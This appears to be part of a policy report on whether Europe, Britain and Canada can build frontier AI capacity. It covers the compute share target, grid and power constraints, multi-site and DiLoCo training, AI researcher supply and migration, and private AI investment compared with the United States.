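The cost of the goal depends on how much everyone else builds. The earlier Europe 2031 draft cites a forecast of 300 GW for the world in 2030, and 15 per cent of that is 45 GW. Europe should have about 2 GW at the end of 2026, so its capacity would have to more than double every year. On EuroHPC's figures, a gigafactory costs roughly €33 billion per gigawatt, so the extra 43 GW would cost about €1.4 trillion. If the world had only 48.5 GW, the lowest of the estimates, Europe would need a little over 7 GW, and the extra capacity would cost around €175 billion. The seven gigafactories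 would provide slightly less than 1 GW in either case.

Most of that money would have to be private, and much of it American, so the fastest way to reach 15 per cent is to welcome the American companies that Europe wants to depend on less. Large data centres also take years to plan and connect to the grid, and Europe 2031 forecasts that most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031 even if governments had decided in 2026.

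The target is also a share of a limited supply. If chip factories are already producing nearly as much as they can, as Europe 2031 argues, building more data centres in Europe will not increase the number of chips in the world. Europe 2031 calculates that about nine percentage points of a 15 per cent share would come from the United States. American companies might move that capacity willingly if they could get power sooner in Europe than at home. Otherwise, European buyers would have to outbid them for chips that the US government can stop Nvidia from exporting.

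## Whether electricity supply and multi-site training change what is possible

AI chips need a lot of electricity, and in much of Europe getting a grid connection takes longer than getting the chips. This makes it hard to build one site big enough for frontier training. Developers can now avoid part of the problem by training a single model at several smaller sites, which would let European countries combine chips that are too scattered for frontier training today. American companies can do the same with far larger sites.

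### How much power a site needs and how it gets connected

Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, which OpenAI probably uses, supplies 636 MW to its computing equipment, more than four times the minimum for a large gigafactory. Epoch AI estimates it holds about 769,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, xAI plans to expand its Colossus site from 350 MW to 1.5 GW, and if past trends continue, training clusters could reach 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than any power plant in the United States produces.

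A developer applies for a connection by telling the grid operator how much power it wants and where. The operator's engineers check whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra load at the busiest hour of the year. If they couldn't, the developer has to wait for new ones and usually pays part of the cost. A new high-voltage line can take a decade, mostly because of permits and local objections. Many developers also apply in several places and build in only one, so many of the projects in the queues will never be built.

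The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that new data centres wait an average of seven to ten years for a grid connection in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, Europe's main markets. Data centres already used more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and the grid operator had in effect stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Since December 2025, Ireland's regulator has allowed them if they bring enough generation or storage to match their demand. In Britain, the queue of large users for a grid connection had grown to about 125 GW by mid-2025, more than twice the country's peak demand.

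Canadian provinces ration connections more openly. Since 2023, Quebec has required government approval for every new connection of 5 MW or more. British Columbia set aside 300 MW for AI over two years, and in 2025 Alberta's grid operator temporarily capped new large connections at 1,200 MW. The 7.5 GW site proposed for Alberta would therefore have to generate most of its own power, using gas.

American developers also wait for grid connections. Epoch AI reports that US grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for 200 MW or more. Some companies start with their own gas turbines and connect to the grid later, as xAI did in Memphis. Europeans could do the same, but gas costs them several times as much.

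### What higher electricity prices add to the bill

Draghi's 2024 report found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. British industry paid about four times the American price in 2023. Quebec's standard rate for large industrial users was about half the American average in 2025.

High electricity prices have a limited effect on the total cost of a large data centre, because the chips cost so much more than the power. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Fairwater Atlanta at $24.1 billion, or $4.8 billion a year over five years. Running 636 MW all year at $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly the American industrial average, would add about $450 million a year. At 2.5 times that price, in the middle of Draghi's range, the power would cost $1.1 billion and the yearly total would rise by about 13 per cent. At four times the price, the total would rise by a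 quarter. A developer that can build anywhere will take an increase of that size into account, as OpenAI evidently did when it paused Stargate UK. But a government that wanted a site at home for strategic reasons could afford to subsidise the difference. It would have more trouble making up for a seven-year wait, since the chips it had planned to install would be obsolete by then.

### Hydropower, nuclear power and old industrial sites

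Power is cheap in some parts of Europe. In northern Sweden and northern Norway, where rivers supply far more electricity than the small population needs, wholesale prices averaged less than €30 per megawatt-hour in 2024, against nearly €80 in Germany. Prices there are low partly because the lines to the south cannot carry all the surplus. A few gigawatts of data centres would use much of that surplus and push prices up, and steelmakers want the same power to replace coal. Hydropower output also falls in dry years. Quebec had to cut its exports sharply in 2023 and 2024 because its reservoirs were low, and its utility, Hydro-Québec, expects the province to need 60 terawatt-hours more a year by 2035 even without a rush of data centres.

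France has the largest surplus. Its net exports reached a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 10 GW, most of it from existing reactors. On paper, that would be enough for dozens of gigafactories. But the surplus is smallest on cold winter evenings, when French homes need electric heating, and in 2022 it disappeared because corrosion had forced many reactors to shut down. The neighbouring countries that buy this electricity would also have to replace it.

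Europe 2031 suggests closed industrial sites in Germany and Poland as another quick source of power. Some still have gigawatt-scale grid connections, which would avoid the wait for new lines, though the electricity would be expensive.

Most of these places could supply several hundred megawatts within a few years, but hardly any could supply several gigawatts. That shortfall rules out frontier training only if the chips have to be in one place.

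### Why ordinary training keeps the chips together

In data parallelism, the simplest way to divide up training, every group of chips holds a full copy of the model. At each step, each group reads a different batch of text and works out how every parameter should change to predict that text better. The groups then average these proposed changes, called gradients, and all make the same change to their copies before starting the next step. Without the averaging, the copies would drift apart into several poorly trained models.

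Training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that sending the gradients at every step over a typical home connection would take 5,000 years in total. Inside a data centre, special cables send each step's gradients in a fraction of a second.

With enough dedicated fibre, a company can train a model across distant sites almost as fast as at a single site. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical American network of 23 sites with 10 GW of power and 4,800 km of cable. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would need to carry 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. It would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent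 of the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has tested a similar method with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 km apart.

### How DiLoCo lets sites work separately

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way to send far less data in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
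2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, up to about 500, on its own share of the text.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference. A central computer averages the differences.
4. The central computer applies the average to the old model and sends the result back to every site.

In its basic form, the update is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = θ_old − η × Δ

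where M is the number of sites, θ_old is the shared model at the last exchange, θ_m is site m's copy after its own training, and η sets the size of the change. If η is 1, the new model is simply the average of the copies. DiLoCo also adds momentum, meaning that each update carries on partly in the direction of earlier ones, which gives much better models than plain averaging.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send a five-hundredth of the data. Later versions reduced the load further by sending the model in pieces while training continues, and by rounding each number to 4 bits instead of 16. In one test in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), rounding to 4 bits raised the model's loss by 0.09 per cent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

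Google's version also removes the need for sites to wait for each other. If one slows down or fails, the central computer merges whatever the others have sent, and the missing site catches up later. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained at eight data centres, Google calculated that a connection of 0.84 gigabits a second would keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time, compared with 198 gigabits a second for ordinary training. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in one run, although the slowest group was 18 per cent slower than the fastest. That would be useful in Europe, where public machines of different ages would have to work together.

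The fibre doesn't have to be especially reliable either. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 km links and found that a small model could miss 2 per cent of exchanges with little harm. Telecoms engineers normally design such links to work 99.999 per cent of the time. Reddy notes that nobody has yet measured what a language model needs late in its training.

Training a model across several sites can also make it slightly worse. Epoch AI cites scaling experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. By naive extrapolation, training across 10,000 sites would take six times the compute to match the result from one site. Google's newer tests are more encouraging. Douillard and colleagues trained 9-billion-parameter models on eight groups of chips. The models averaged 68.0 on text tests, against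 67.8 with ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, against 56.2. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so the result may not hold for them.

### The largest runs so far

| Model | Parameters | Where it was trained | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | Chips busy 82% of the time |
| Google's test model (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions | About as fast as in one data centre |
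| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, most with 8 Nvidia B200s | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 older A100s in five US data centres | About 65% of centralised speed |

Google's run used connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distance. The team's paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning conventional training between regions would reserve much more bandwidth.

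*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence on the quality of models trained across many sites. Anyone with suitable chips could join the training over an ordinary internet connection. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. They sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model and saved the rest for later rounds, which compressed the data more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024.

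Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. That is roughly a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Orion-100B has more parameters, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest such run announced. Whether it is the largest depends on what one counts, because 0G, a company that sells decentralised AI services, lists a 107-billion-parameter model from 2025. But 48 A100s running for a whole year would perform less than half as many operations as Covenant's participants did.

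In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade, but it thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible. European governments would have an easier task than these volunteers because they would have a few large sites, good fibre and operators they can trust.

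### RAND's three bottlenecks

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele asked what multi-site training could do for Europe. They think Europe is behind mainly because it lacks capital, but they focus on three other obstacles to building one large training site: electricity, compute and politics.

Splitting a training run across several sites could make electricity much easier to secure. Utilities would rather promise power to several smaller sites than to one that needs several gigawatts, because a single customer that size could go bankrupt or change its plans. A developer can also apply for power in several countries at once, so the waits overlap. Sites that can slow down when demand is high, without stopping the whole run, put less strain on the grid. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres that agreed to cut their use for 22 hours a year. Google's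 method suits such cuts well, because a site can leave a run for an evening and rejoin it.

Europe's chips sit in clusters that are each too small for frontier work. Distributed training could let these clusters serve as one resource, though it adds no chips.

Training across several sites would ease the dispute over where to put a joint laboratory, because more member states could host a site and share the benefits. Countries outside the EU could also join more easily, and EuroHPC already has the institutions to run such a project. Multi-site training would do little to settle who owns the finished model or who decides what to train. It would also make the model harder to protect, because in data parallelism every site holds a full copy, so a thief would only have to breach the least secure site.

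Andersson Lipcsey and Negele want the EU to map spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre, approve candidate sites in advance and clarify how data protection law applies to training data that crosses borders. They also want it to harmonise permits, partly through the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act.

### Five European sites as one

If Norway, Sweden, Finland, France and Spain each provided a 150 MW site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the 500,000 chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is 17 times California's threshold, and one site alone would need 500 days to do the same. If splitting the training across sites reduces efficiency as much as the older experiments suggest, the model would be about as good as one trained with 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations at a single site. That is still two and a half times what xAI used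 for Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025.

Suppose the model has 5 trillion parameters and each training step takes five seconds. If the sites exchanged 16-bit gradients at every step and had a quarter of a second to do it, each link would have to carry 320 terabits a second, about the capacity of seven pairs of modern fibres. With DiLoCo, the sites could exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps and spread each transfer over the 500 seconds those steps take. Each site would then need only 40 gigabits a second in each direction, which existing networks could provide.

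Fibre would therefore be a minor problem. The chips and buildings would cost about €25 billion at EuroHPC's prices, and the five governments would have to reserve all five sites for the same 100 days. Fairwater Atlanta, which is already running, could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in that time on the same assumptions.

### Reinforcement learning, inference and the leaders' own networks

Newer training methods suit scattered sites better than pretraining does. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes to generating the model's many attempts at each problem. Computers that are far apart can do this because each can work from a copy of the model that is a few updates old. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the American company Prime Intellect to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, more than 800 machines helped generate these attempts, which took four times as much compute as the training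 itself. Inference is even easier to spread out, because each copy of a model can answer users without contacting the others. As laboratories put more of their compute into reinforcement learning and inference, Europe loses less by having many medium-sized sites.

American companies are already doing the same with bigger sites. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* reports that Microsoft has linked its Fairwater Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power for them, and to combine sites mainly for clusters above 10 GW.

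Europe reaches the limit of a single site much earlier than the United States, so distributed training should help it more for the next few years. It could let Europe train a frontier-scale model when it otherwise couldn't. But once both can pool all their chips across sites, the total number of chips matters most, and Andersson Lipcsey and Negele forecast that the United States will still have six times as many as Europe in 2030.

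## Whether the researchers are there and whether they stay

Europe's shortage of AI researchers is much less severe than its shortage of chips. At the start of 2026 it had 9 per cent as much AI compute as the United States, but about half as many of the researchers who present at the field's biggest conference. Britain and Canada also have many researchers for their size. But all three regions lack people who have trained a frontier model, most of whom work for American companies.

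### Shares of papers and citations

China published 17.8 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2024, Europe 11.1 per cent and the United States 7.3 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. Its figures for North America imply about 1 per cent for Canada. The true shares are all higher, because the database gives no country for 39 per cent of publications. Europe received 19.5 per cent of citations, compared with 20.6 per cent for China and 12.6 per cent for the United States. The average European paper was therefore cited about as often as the average American one.

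These shares depend on what counts as AI. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 publications for 2024, while Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) gives a total of 60,000. Both put China first. The EU used to lead. The Max Planck Society's *AI under pressure* puts the EU's share at 37 per cent for 2005 to 2015 and 30 per cent for 2021, when China had 42 per cent. Each set of figures adds up to exactly 100 when the American share is included, so they must be shares of the three regions' combined output, not the world's.

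Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026) reports that 26.7 per cent of British AI papers are among the most-cited tenth of papers worldwide, compared with 18.2 per cent of AI papers globally. But Britain's share of all AI publications is falling.

Conference papers are a more selective measure, since NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, accepts about a quarter of submissions. In March 2026 The Economist published an analysis of 600 randomly chosen papers, with almost 4,000 authors in total, from the December 2025 conference. The first two columns below use its country counts, and the last uses Stanford HAI's list, which credits a paper to every country where one of its authors works.

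| | Share of NeurIPS 2025 researchers | Researchers per head (US = 100) | Papers among the 100 most cited of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | About 9.5% | 23 | 8 (Germany alone) |
| UK | About 4% | 63 | 9 |
| Canada | About 2.4% | 64 | 5 |
| United States | 32% | 100 | 46 |
| China | 37% | 29 | 41 |

Britain and Canada have nearly two-thirds as many of these researchers per person as the United States and more than twice as many as China. The EU has fewer per person than China. Germany has about half the American rate, so the average for the other member states is below the EU figure. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, which covers the whole conference, gives similar results, with Canada at 67 per cent of the American rate, Britain at 57 and Germany at 42.

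Europe looks much stronger under broader definitions of AI talent. The EIT Deep Tech Talent Initiative's *Europe's AI Workforce* cites a finding that Europe has 30 per cent more AI professionals per head than the United States. That group includes many people who apply existing methods and have never published a paper. These people matter a great deal for adoption but less for building a frontier model.

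### British research without DeepMind

Many of Britain's best-known papers come from Google DeepMind, whose American owner decides what it publishes. In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute estimated that Britain's share of citations to the 100 leading recent AI papers was about 8 per cent, or about 2 per cent without DeepMind.

DeepMind now probably accounts for less of Britain's total. Britain contributed to nine of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, and Google, including DeepMind, contributed to seven. Even if all seven had a British author, Britain would still have two without them. It would probably have more, because Google also has large research teams elsewhere.

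Removing DeepMind changes conference totals much less. Paper Copilot lists 550 authorships for Google worldwide and 1,044 for Britain. If a fifth of Google's were British, removing them would reduce Britain's total by about a tenth. British universities therefore account for most of the authorships, while DeepMind has produced a large part of the most influential work. Canada has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Google and Nvidia both run research groups in Toronto.

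### What papers no longer reveal

Leading companies now publish less of what they know. According to Stanford HAI, companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. Yet companies made more than 90 per cent of notable models in 2025, while universities made one. Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without the training code. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had started delaying some generative AI papers by six months.

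The conference data therefore probably miss many of the people who matter most for frontier models. The Economist acknowledges that much of America's best talent works in secretive laboratories, and that Chinese academics often need conference papers to get promoted. So China's lead at NeurIPS may overstate its strength.

Europe's strength in research has not produced many models. In 2025 the United States released 50 notable models, China 30, Europe two and Canada one. A country that publishes many good papers can train researchers, but it may have nobody who has kept a training run going for months on tens of thousands of chips. People learn to do that mostly through practice, and few organisations can afford runs that large.

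### From first degree to later jobs

The best-known study of where AI researchers go is by MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* sets out three questions: where top researchers come from, where they work and what path they took. MacroPolo sampled 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 and used the country of their first degree as a stand-in for their origin.

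*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that Europe had trained 17 per cent of the sampled authors but employed only 10 per cent, while the United States had trained 20 per cent and employed 59 per cent. Among those at American institutions, 11 per cent had a European first degree. They made up about 6.5 per cent of the whole sample, so nearly four in ten of the European-trained researchers were working in the United States. This figure is rough because the sample contained only about 115 European-trained researchers.

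Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-trained researchers who had worked in America in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, despite political tension and visa trouble. If Europeans are as settled, few will come home without a strong reason.

Many people leave Canada soon after they graduate. In 2018 Zachary Spicer and colleagues examined the online profiles of people who had graduated in 2015 and 2016 from three leading Canadian universities (Toronto, Waterloo and British Columbia). About a quarter of the science and technology graduates were working abroad, as were about two-thirds of the software engineers. They had all graduated before Canada's AI strategy could have had much effect.

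For later moves, Stanford HAI reports average monthly net migration using data from the company Zeki, which identifies authors and inventors outside China from their papers, datasets and models. Over the whole of 2025, Britain gained 62 people and France one, while Germany lost 29 and Canada 85. Canada's loss was less than 0.3 per cent of its 31,450 AI authors and inventors. The United States gained 312, down from an annual rate of almost 3,900 at its peak in 2022.

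These losses are too small to drain a country of researchers. But the figures count a new PhD the same as the head of a training team, so a country could gain researchers overall and still lose the few it needs most.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, covers a much larger group. It compares the online profiles of about 1.6 million AI professionals in April 2024 and September 2025. For the first time in Interface's data, more of them moved from the United States to Europe than the other way. Germany had more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers and was catching up with Britain. France was struggling to attract foreigners, and its visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9 per cent in 2025.

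Interface sorted the profiles with a language model that was right on 80 of 100 test profiles, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent. The data largely omit China and people without a public profile. Inferring someone's origin from the country of their degree also works badly for Britain, where 18 per cent of undergraduates come from abroad.

The consultancy BCG's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026) is less encouraging. It finds that the slowdown in migration is sharpest in Canada, the UK and Europe, and that the United States is extending its lead as a destination. BCG's figures cover highly skilled people in general, so both findings could be right. AI workers have their own reasons to avoid the United States, including the $100,000 fee on new skilled-worker visas that the Trump administration announced in September 2025. Stanford HAI finds that 89 per cent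 fewer AI researchers and developers now move there than in 2017. That gives Europe, Britain and Canada a better chance of keeping people, though the slowdown is weak evidence about those who left years ago.

### The 87 most-cited researchers

In their blueprint for a multinational laboratory, Adrien Abecassis and colleagues rely on the claim that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They took the 100 most-cited people who use the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers.

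In MacroPolo's sample for 2019, 51 per cent of the authors had trained outside the United States and China, but only 30 per cent worked outside them. Counting anyone who met either condition would give between 51 and 81 per cent. So even if the figure of 87 is right, far fewer may already work in the countries that might join.

It also includes people from India, Israel or Iran, who would not be coming home if they moved to Paris or Montreal. Citations build up over decades, so such lists favour people with long careers. Prosus' *The Talent Paradox* makes a similar case for Europe from a list of the ten most-cited AI scholars, which includes Hinton and Bengio. Famous scientists attract students and money, but a frontier laboratory also needs engineers in their thirties whom hardly anyone cites. A useful count would cover people who have recently worked on very large training runs and would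 consider moving.

### Pay, chips and colleagues

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The New York Times reported that, in the same year, Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays well for the public sector, has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is more than most European professors earn.

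Much of the difference in pay comes from shares. Current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares in October 2025. A European start-up can also offer shares, but a researcher with a mortgage may prefer shares that investors already want to buy.

Access to chips is another reason to leave. Dividing each region's compute by its number of researchers in The Economist's sample of conference authors gives the United States nearly six times as much per researcher as Europe. Chips aren't shared equally among those researchers, but one whose experiment needs many chips has a better chance of running it in California.

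Researchers also want to work with colleagues who know more than they do. Amsterdam has 2.5 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants, not far behind San Francisco's 3.3, so European cities can offer many colleagues in the field. But they have far fewer people who have trained a model at the largest scale.

Pay would be a fairly small problem for a properly funded frontier laboratory. A staff of 1,000 at an average of $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of the $125 billion a year in Leicht's plan. The laboratory might need fewer than 1,000 people. The Economist examined 483 contributors to GPT-5, some of whom worked in marketing and design.

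DeepSeek is evidence that a country can train such a team itself. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of all 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China. China has far more graduates to choose from, but Germany's 17,000 researchers and engineers are also many more than one laboratory needs. DeepSeek gave its staff ambitious work and access to thousands of chips, which few European employers can offer.

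### American offices and new companies

American companies increasingly go where the researchers are. OpenAI opened its first foreign office in London in 2023 and said in February 2026 that it would make the city its largest research centre outside the United States. Anthropic has an office there too, and in 2024 Microsoft opened an AI laboratory in London under Jordan Hoffmann, who had worked at DeepMind.

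These offices let people earn something close to American pay without leaving Britain. They also make hiring harder for other employers in London. A university or start-up that once competed with DeepMind for staff now competes with several similar companies.

New companies give senior people another reason to stay. LeCun's AMI Labs in Paris and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence in London could each attract researchers who would otherwise go to California. Joelle Pineau, a professor at McGill University who led Meta's fundamental AI research, joined Cohere in 2025 as its chief AI officer. In Freiburg, several of the people who developed Stable Diffusion founded the image-model company Black Forest Labs. A few experienced people can matter a lot because they can teach a whole team what they learned elsewhere.

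### Public recruitment schemes

The EU, Britain and Canada launched recruitment schemes in 2025, after the American government cut research funding and tightened visa rules. The schemes cover many sciences, so only part of the money will go to AI.

The EU's Choose Europe initiative provides €500 million for 2025 to 2027, including larger grants for scientists who move to the EU. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, the EU's main programme for mobile young researchers, drew 17,058 applications in 2025, about 65 per cent more than the year before. The budget did not grow nearly as fast, so most of the extra applicants will not have received a fellowship.

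The Global Talent Taskforce helps leading researchers and entrepreneurs move to Britain, and a separate £54 million fund pays for 60 to 80 researchers over five years. The fund provides £135,000 to £180,000 per researcher per year, including research costs. That could attract an American professor who has lost a grant, but hardly anyone at OpenAI.

Canada's programme is much larger. The government has promised C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers, or about C$1.7 million each, spread over as long as 12 years. Each researcher's share can set up a good university laboratory but won't buy many chips.

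Long-term funding may matter more than the size of the first offer. A researcher who moves for a three-year grant has to consider what happens when it ends and whether there is another employer nearby. Interface warns that governments are scaling back schemes to bring researchers home just as American policy makes those schemes most useful. It also found that 10 of the first 13 planned AI factories were not near existing groups of AI workers.

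### Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii

Canada has had this kind of policy the longest. Its 2017 strategy paid for professorships at three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The professors, known as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, get several years of research funding and teach at nearby universities. Many also work part-time for companies, so they don't have to choose between a university post and industry pay.

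The institutes have probably helped Canada keep a strong research base. According to Stanford HAI, Canada has 76 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States and 50 in Britain. Canada also attracted many researchers around 2020, three years after the strategy began, but American visa restrictions were driving people to Canada at the time, so the institutes were not the only cause. By 2025, slightly more researchers were leaving Canada than arriving.

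The three institutes were good at training researchers, but few Canadian companies could hire them for frontier work. Cohere's growth may change that. Ottawa's investment in the company could therefore do more to keep Mila's and Vector's graduates in Canada than another round of professorships.

### Whether foreign laboratories build local skill or absorb it

Meta's laboratory in Paris is the best example of a foreign company building local skill. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix both did their doctorates there, and it gave them enough chips to learn how to train large language models, which no French university could have done. Fourteen people wrote Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama model, and at least five of them later worked at Mistral.

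DeepMind opened its first office outside Britain in Edmonton in 2017, led by Richard Sutton and two colleagues from the University of Alberta. Google closed it in early 2023 while cutting costs worldwide. The professors kept their university posts, so Edmonton kept its research group, but a decision made in California deprived the city of an employer that could offer industry pay and compute.

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, used data from 2004 to 2018 and found that after AI professors left North American universities for industry, students at those universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was strongest for senior professors and those who worked on deep learning. Part-time arrangements like Canada's avoid some of this damage.

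A foreign laboratory helps the local economy most if its staff can leave and use what they have learned. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-compete clauses for as long as a year. The company paid them to stay at home, and some of their knowledge was out of date by the time they could join a rival. California does not enforce such clauses. Britain could adopt the same rule at almost no cost to the taxpayer, although companies might then put fewer of their most sensitive projects in London.

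Foreign laboratories have probably built more skill in Paris and London than they have taken away. Without them, many of their researchers would have moved to California. But local companies benefit only if they have the money and chips to hire these researchers back.

### What AI-assisted research does to a large talent pool

AI agents now do much of the programming and routine experimental work that used to occupy junior researchers. This could help a region that is short of people, but Europe is shorter of chips than of people, so it may reduce the value of having so many researchers there.

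Suppose 1,000 European researchers each run one experiment at a time, and each experiment needs 100 chips. Together they use 100,000 chips, most of the roughly 123,000 Europe had at the start of 2026. If agents take over enough of the work for each researcher to run ten experiments at a time, the group could use a million chips, but about 120 researchers could use Europe's entire stock. The other 880 would add little unless they had better ideas about which experiments to run.

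Good judgement becomes more valuable in this situation, because a bad experiment wastes chips that somebody else needed. A small group of excellent researchers could matter more than before, which is a reason to make a few very generous offers rather than many modest ones. Many ordinary engineers would still help with adoption, since hospitals and factories need people who understand both the models and the work.

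The next generation may have trouble getting started. Interface notes that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024, while older developers have kept finding work. If European companies also stop hiring beginners, universities could keep producing good graduates who never get the experience frontier laboratories want.

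## Whether capital and regulation let large AI companies grow

Hiring experienced researchers and buying them enough chips takes a great deal of capital, and Europe's AI companies raise far less of it than American ones. Some people blame timid investors and divided financial markets, and others blame regulation. The figures support the first explanation better, but neither explains the biggest American advantage, which is that a handful of technology companies can pay for AI out of their own profits.

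### Investment in 2025 and 2026

The first two columns of the table come from Stanford HAI, which counts private funding of AI companies. Stanford HAI gives no EU total, so the EU figure here is its figure for Europe minus Britain, which still includes a few countries outside the EU. The last column comes from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, published in February 2026.

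| | Private AI investment, 2025 | Share of GDP | AI venture capital, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 0.93% | $194 billion |
| EU | At most $15 billion | At most 0.07% | $15.8 billion |
| UK | $5.9 billion | 0.15% | $13.8 billion |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | 0.19% | No figure |

The databases differ most on Britain. Three deals worth $6.7 billion make up about half of the OECD's British total, so classifying a single company differently could change the figure a lot. On either count, the United States is far ahead, even relative to the size of its economy. The gap widened in 2025, when private AI investment grew by 160 per cent in the United States and 7 per cent in Europe.

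Europe has done much better at raising AI funding in 2026. *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) reports that European AI companies raised $18.8 billion between July and September, against $61 billion in North America. North American companies therefore raised about three times as much as European ones, whereas in 2025 US companies raised nearly fourteen times as much. The quarter makes Europe's position look stronger than it is, though, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic raised a new giant round. Four deals also supplied almost 40 per cent of all European start-up funding, including a $3.36 billion convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) for the data-centre company Nscale.

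European tech funding was also strong in November, mainly because of a $5 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company in London, according to Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026). The round was larger than Mistral's in September, which had been the largest ever for a European company. But Alphabet founded Isomorphic, so whether the new record counts as European depends, as with DeepMind, on how much ownership matters.

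### One American round and the cloud companies' spending

In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. That was more than five times what all of Europe's AI companies had raised in 2025, and about 25 times what Canada's had. It was also more than the $81 billion that the investment firm Atomico counts for European start-ups of every kind (Tech.eu, *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges*, 2026). In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion, nearly twice Britain's total for 2025, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

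OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank, so none of the $110 billion came from ordinary venture funds. Amazon sells computing capacity and Nvidia sells chips, so both can expect some of the money to come back as orders, a reason to invest that a European pension fund does not have. Europe's nearest equivalent is ASML's €1.3 billion investment in Mistral, about 1 per cent of the size.

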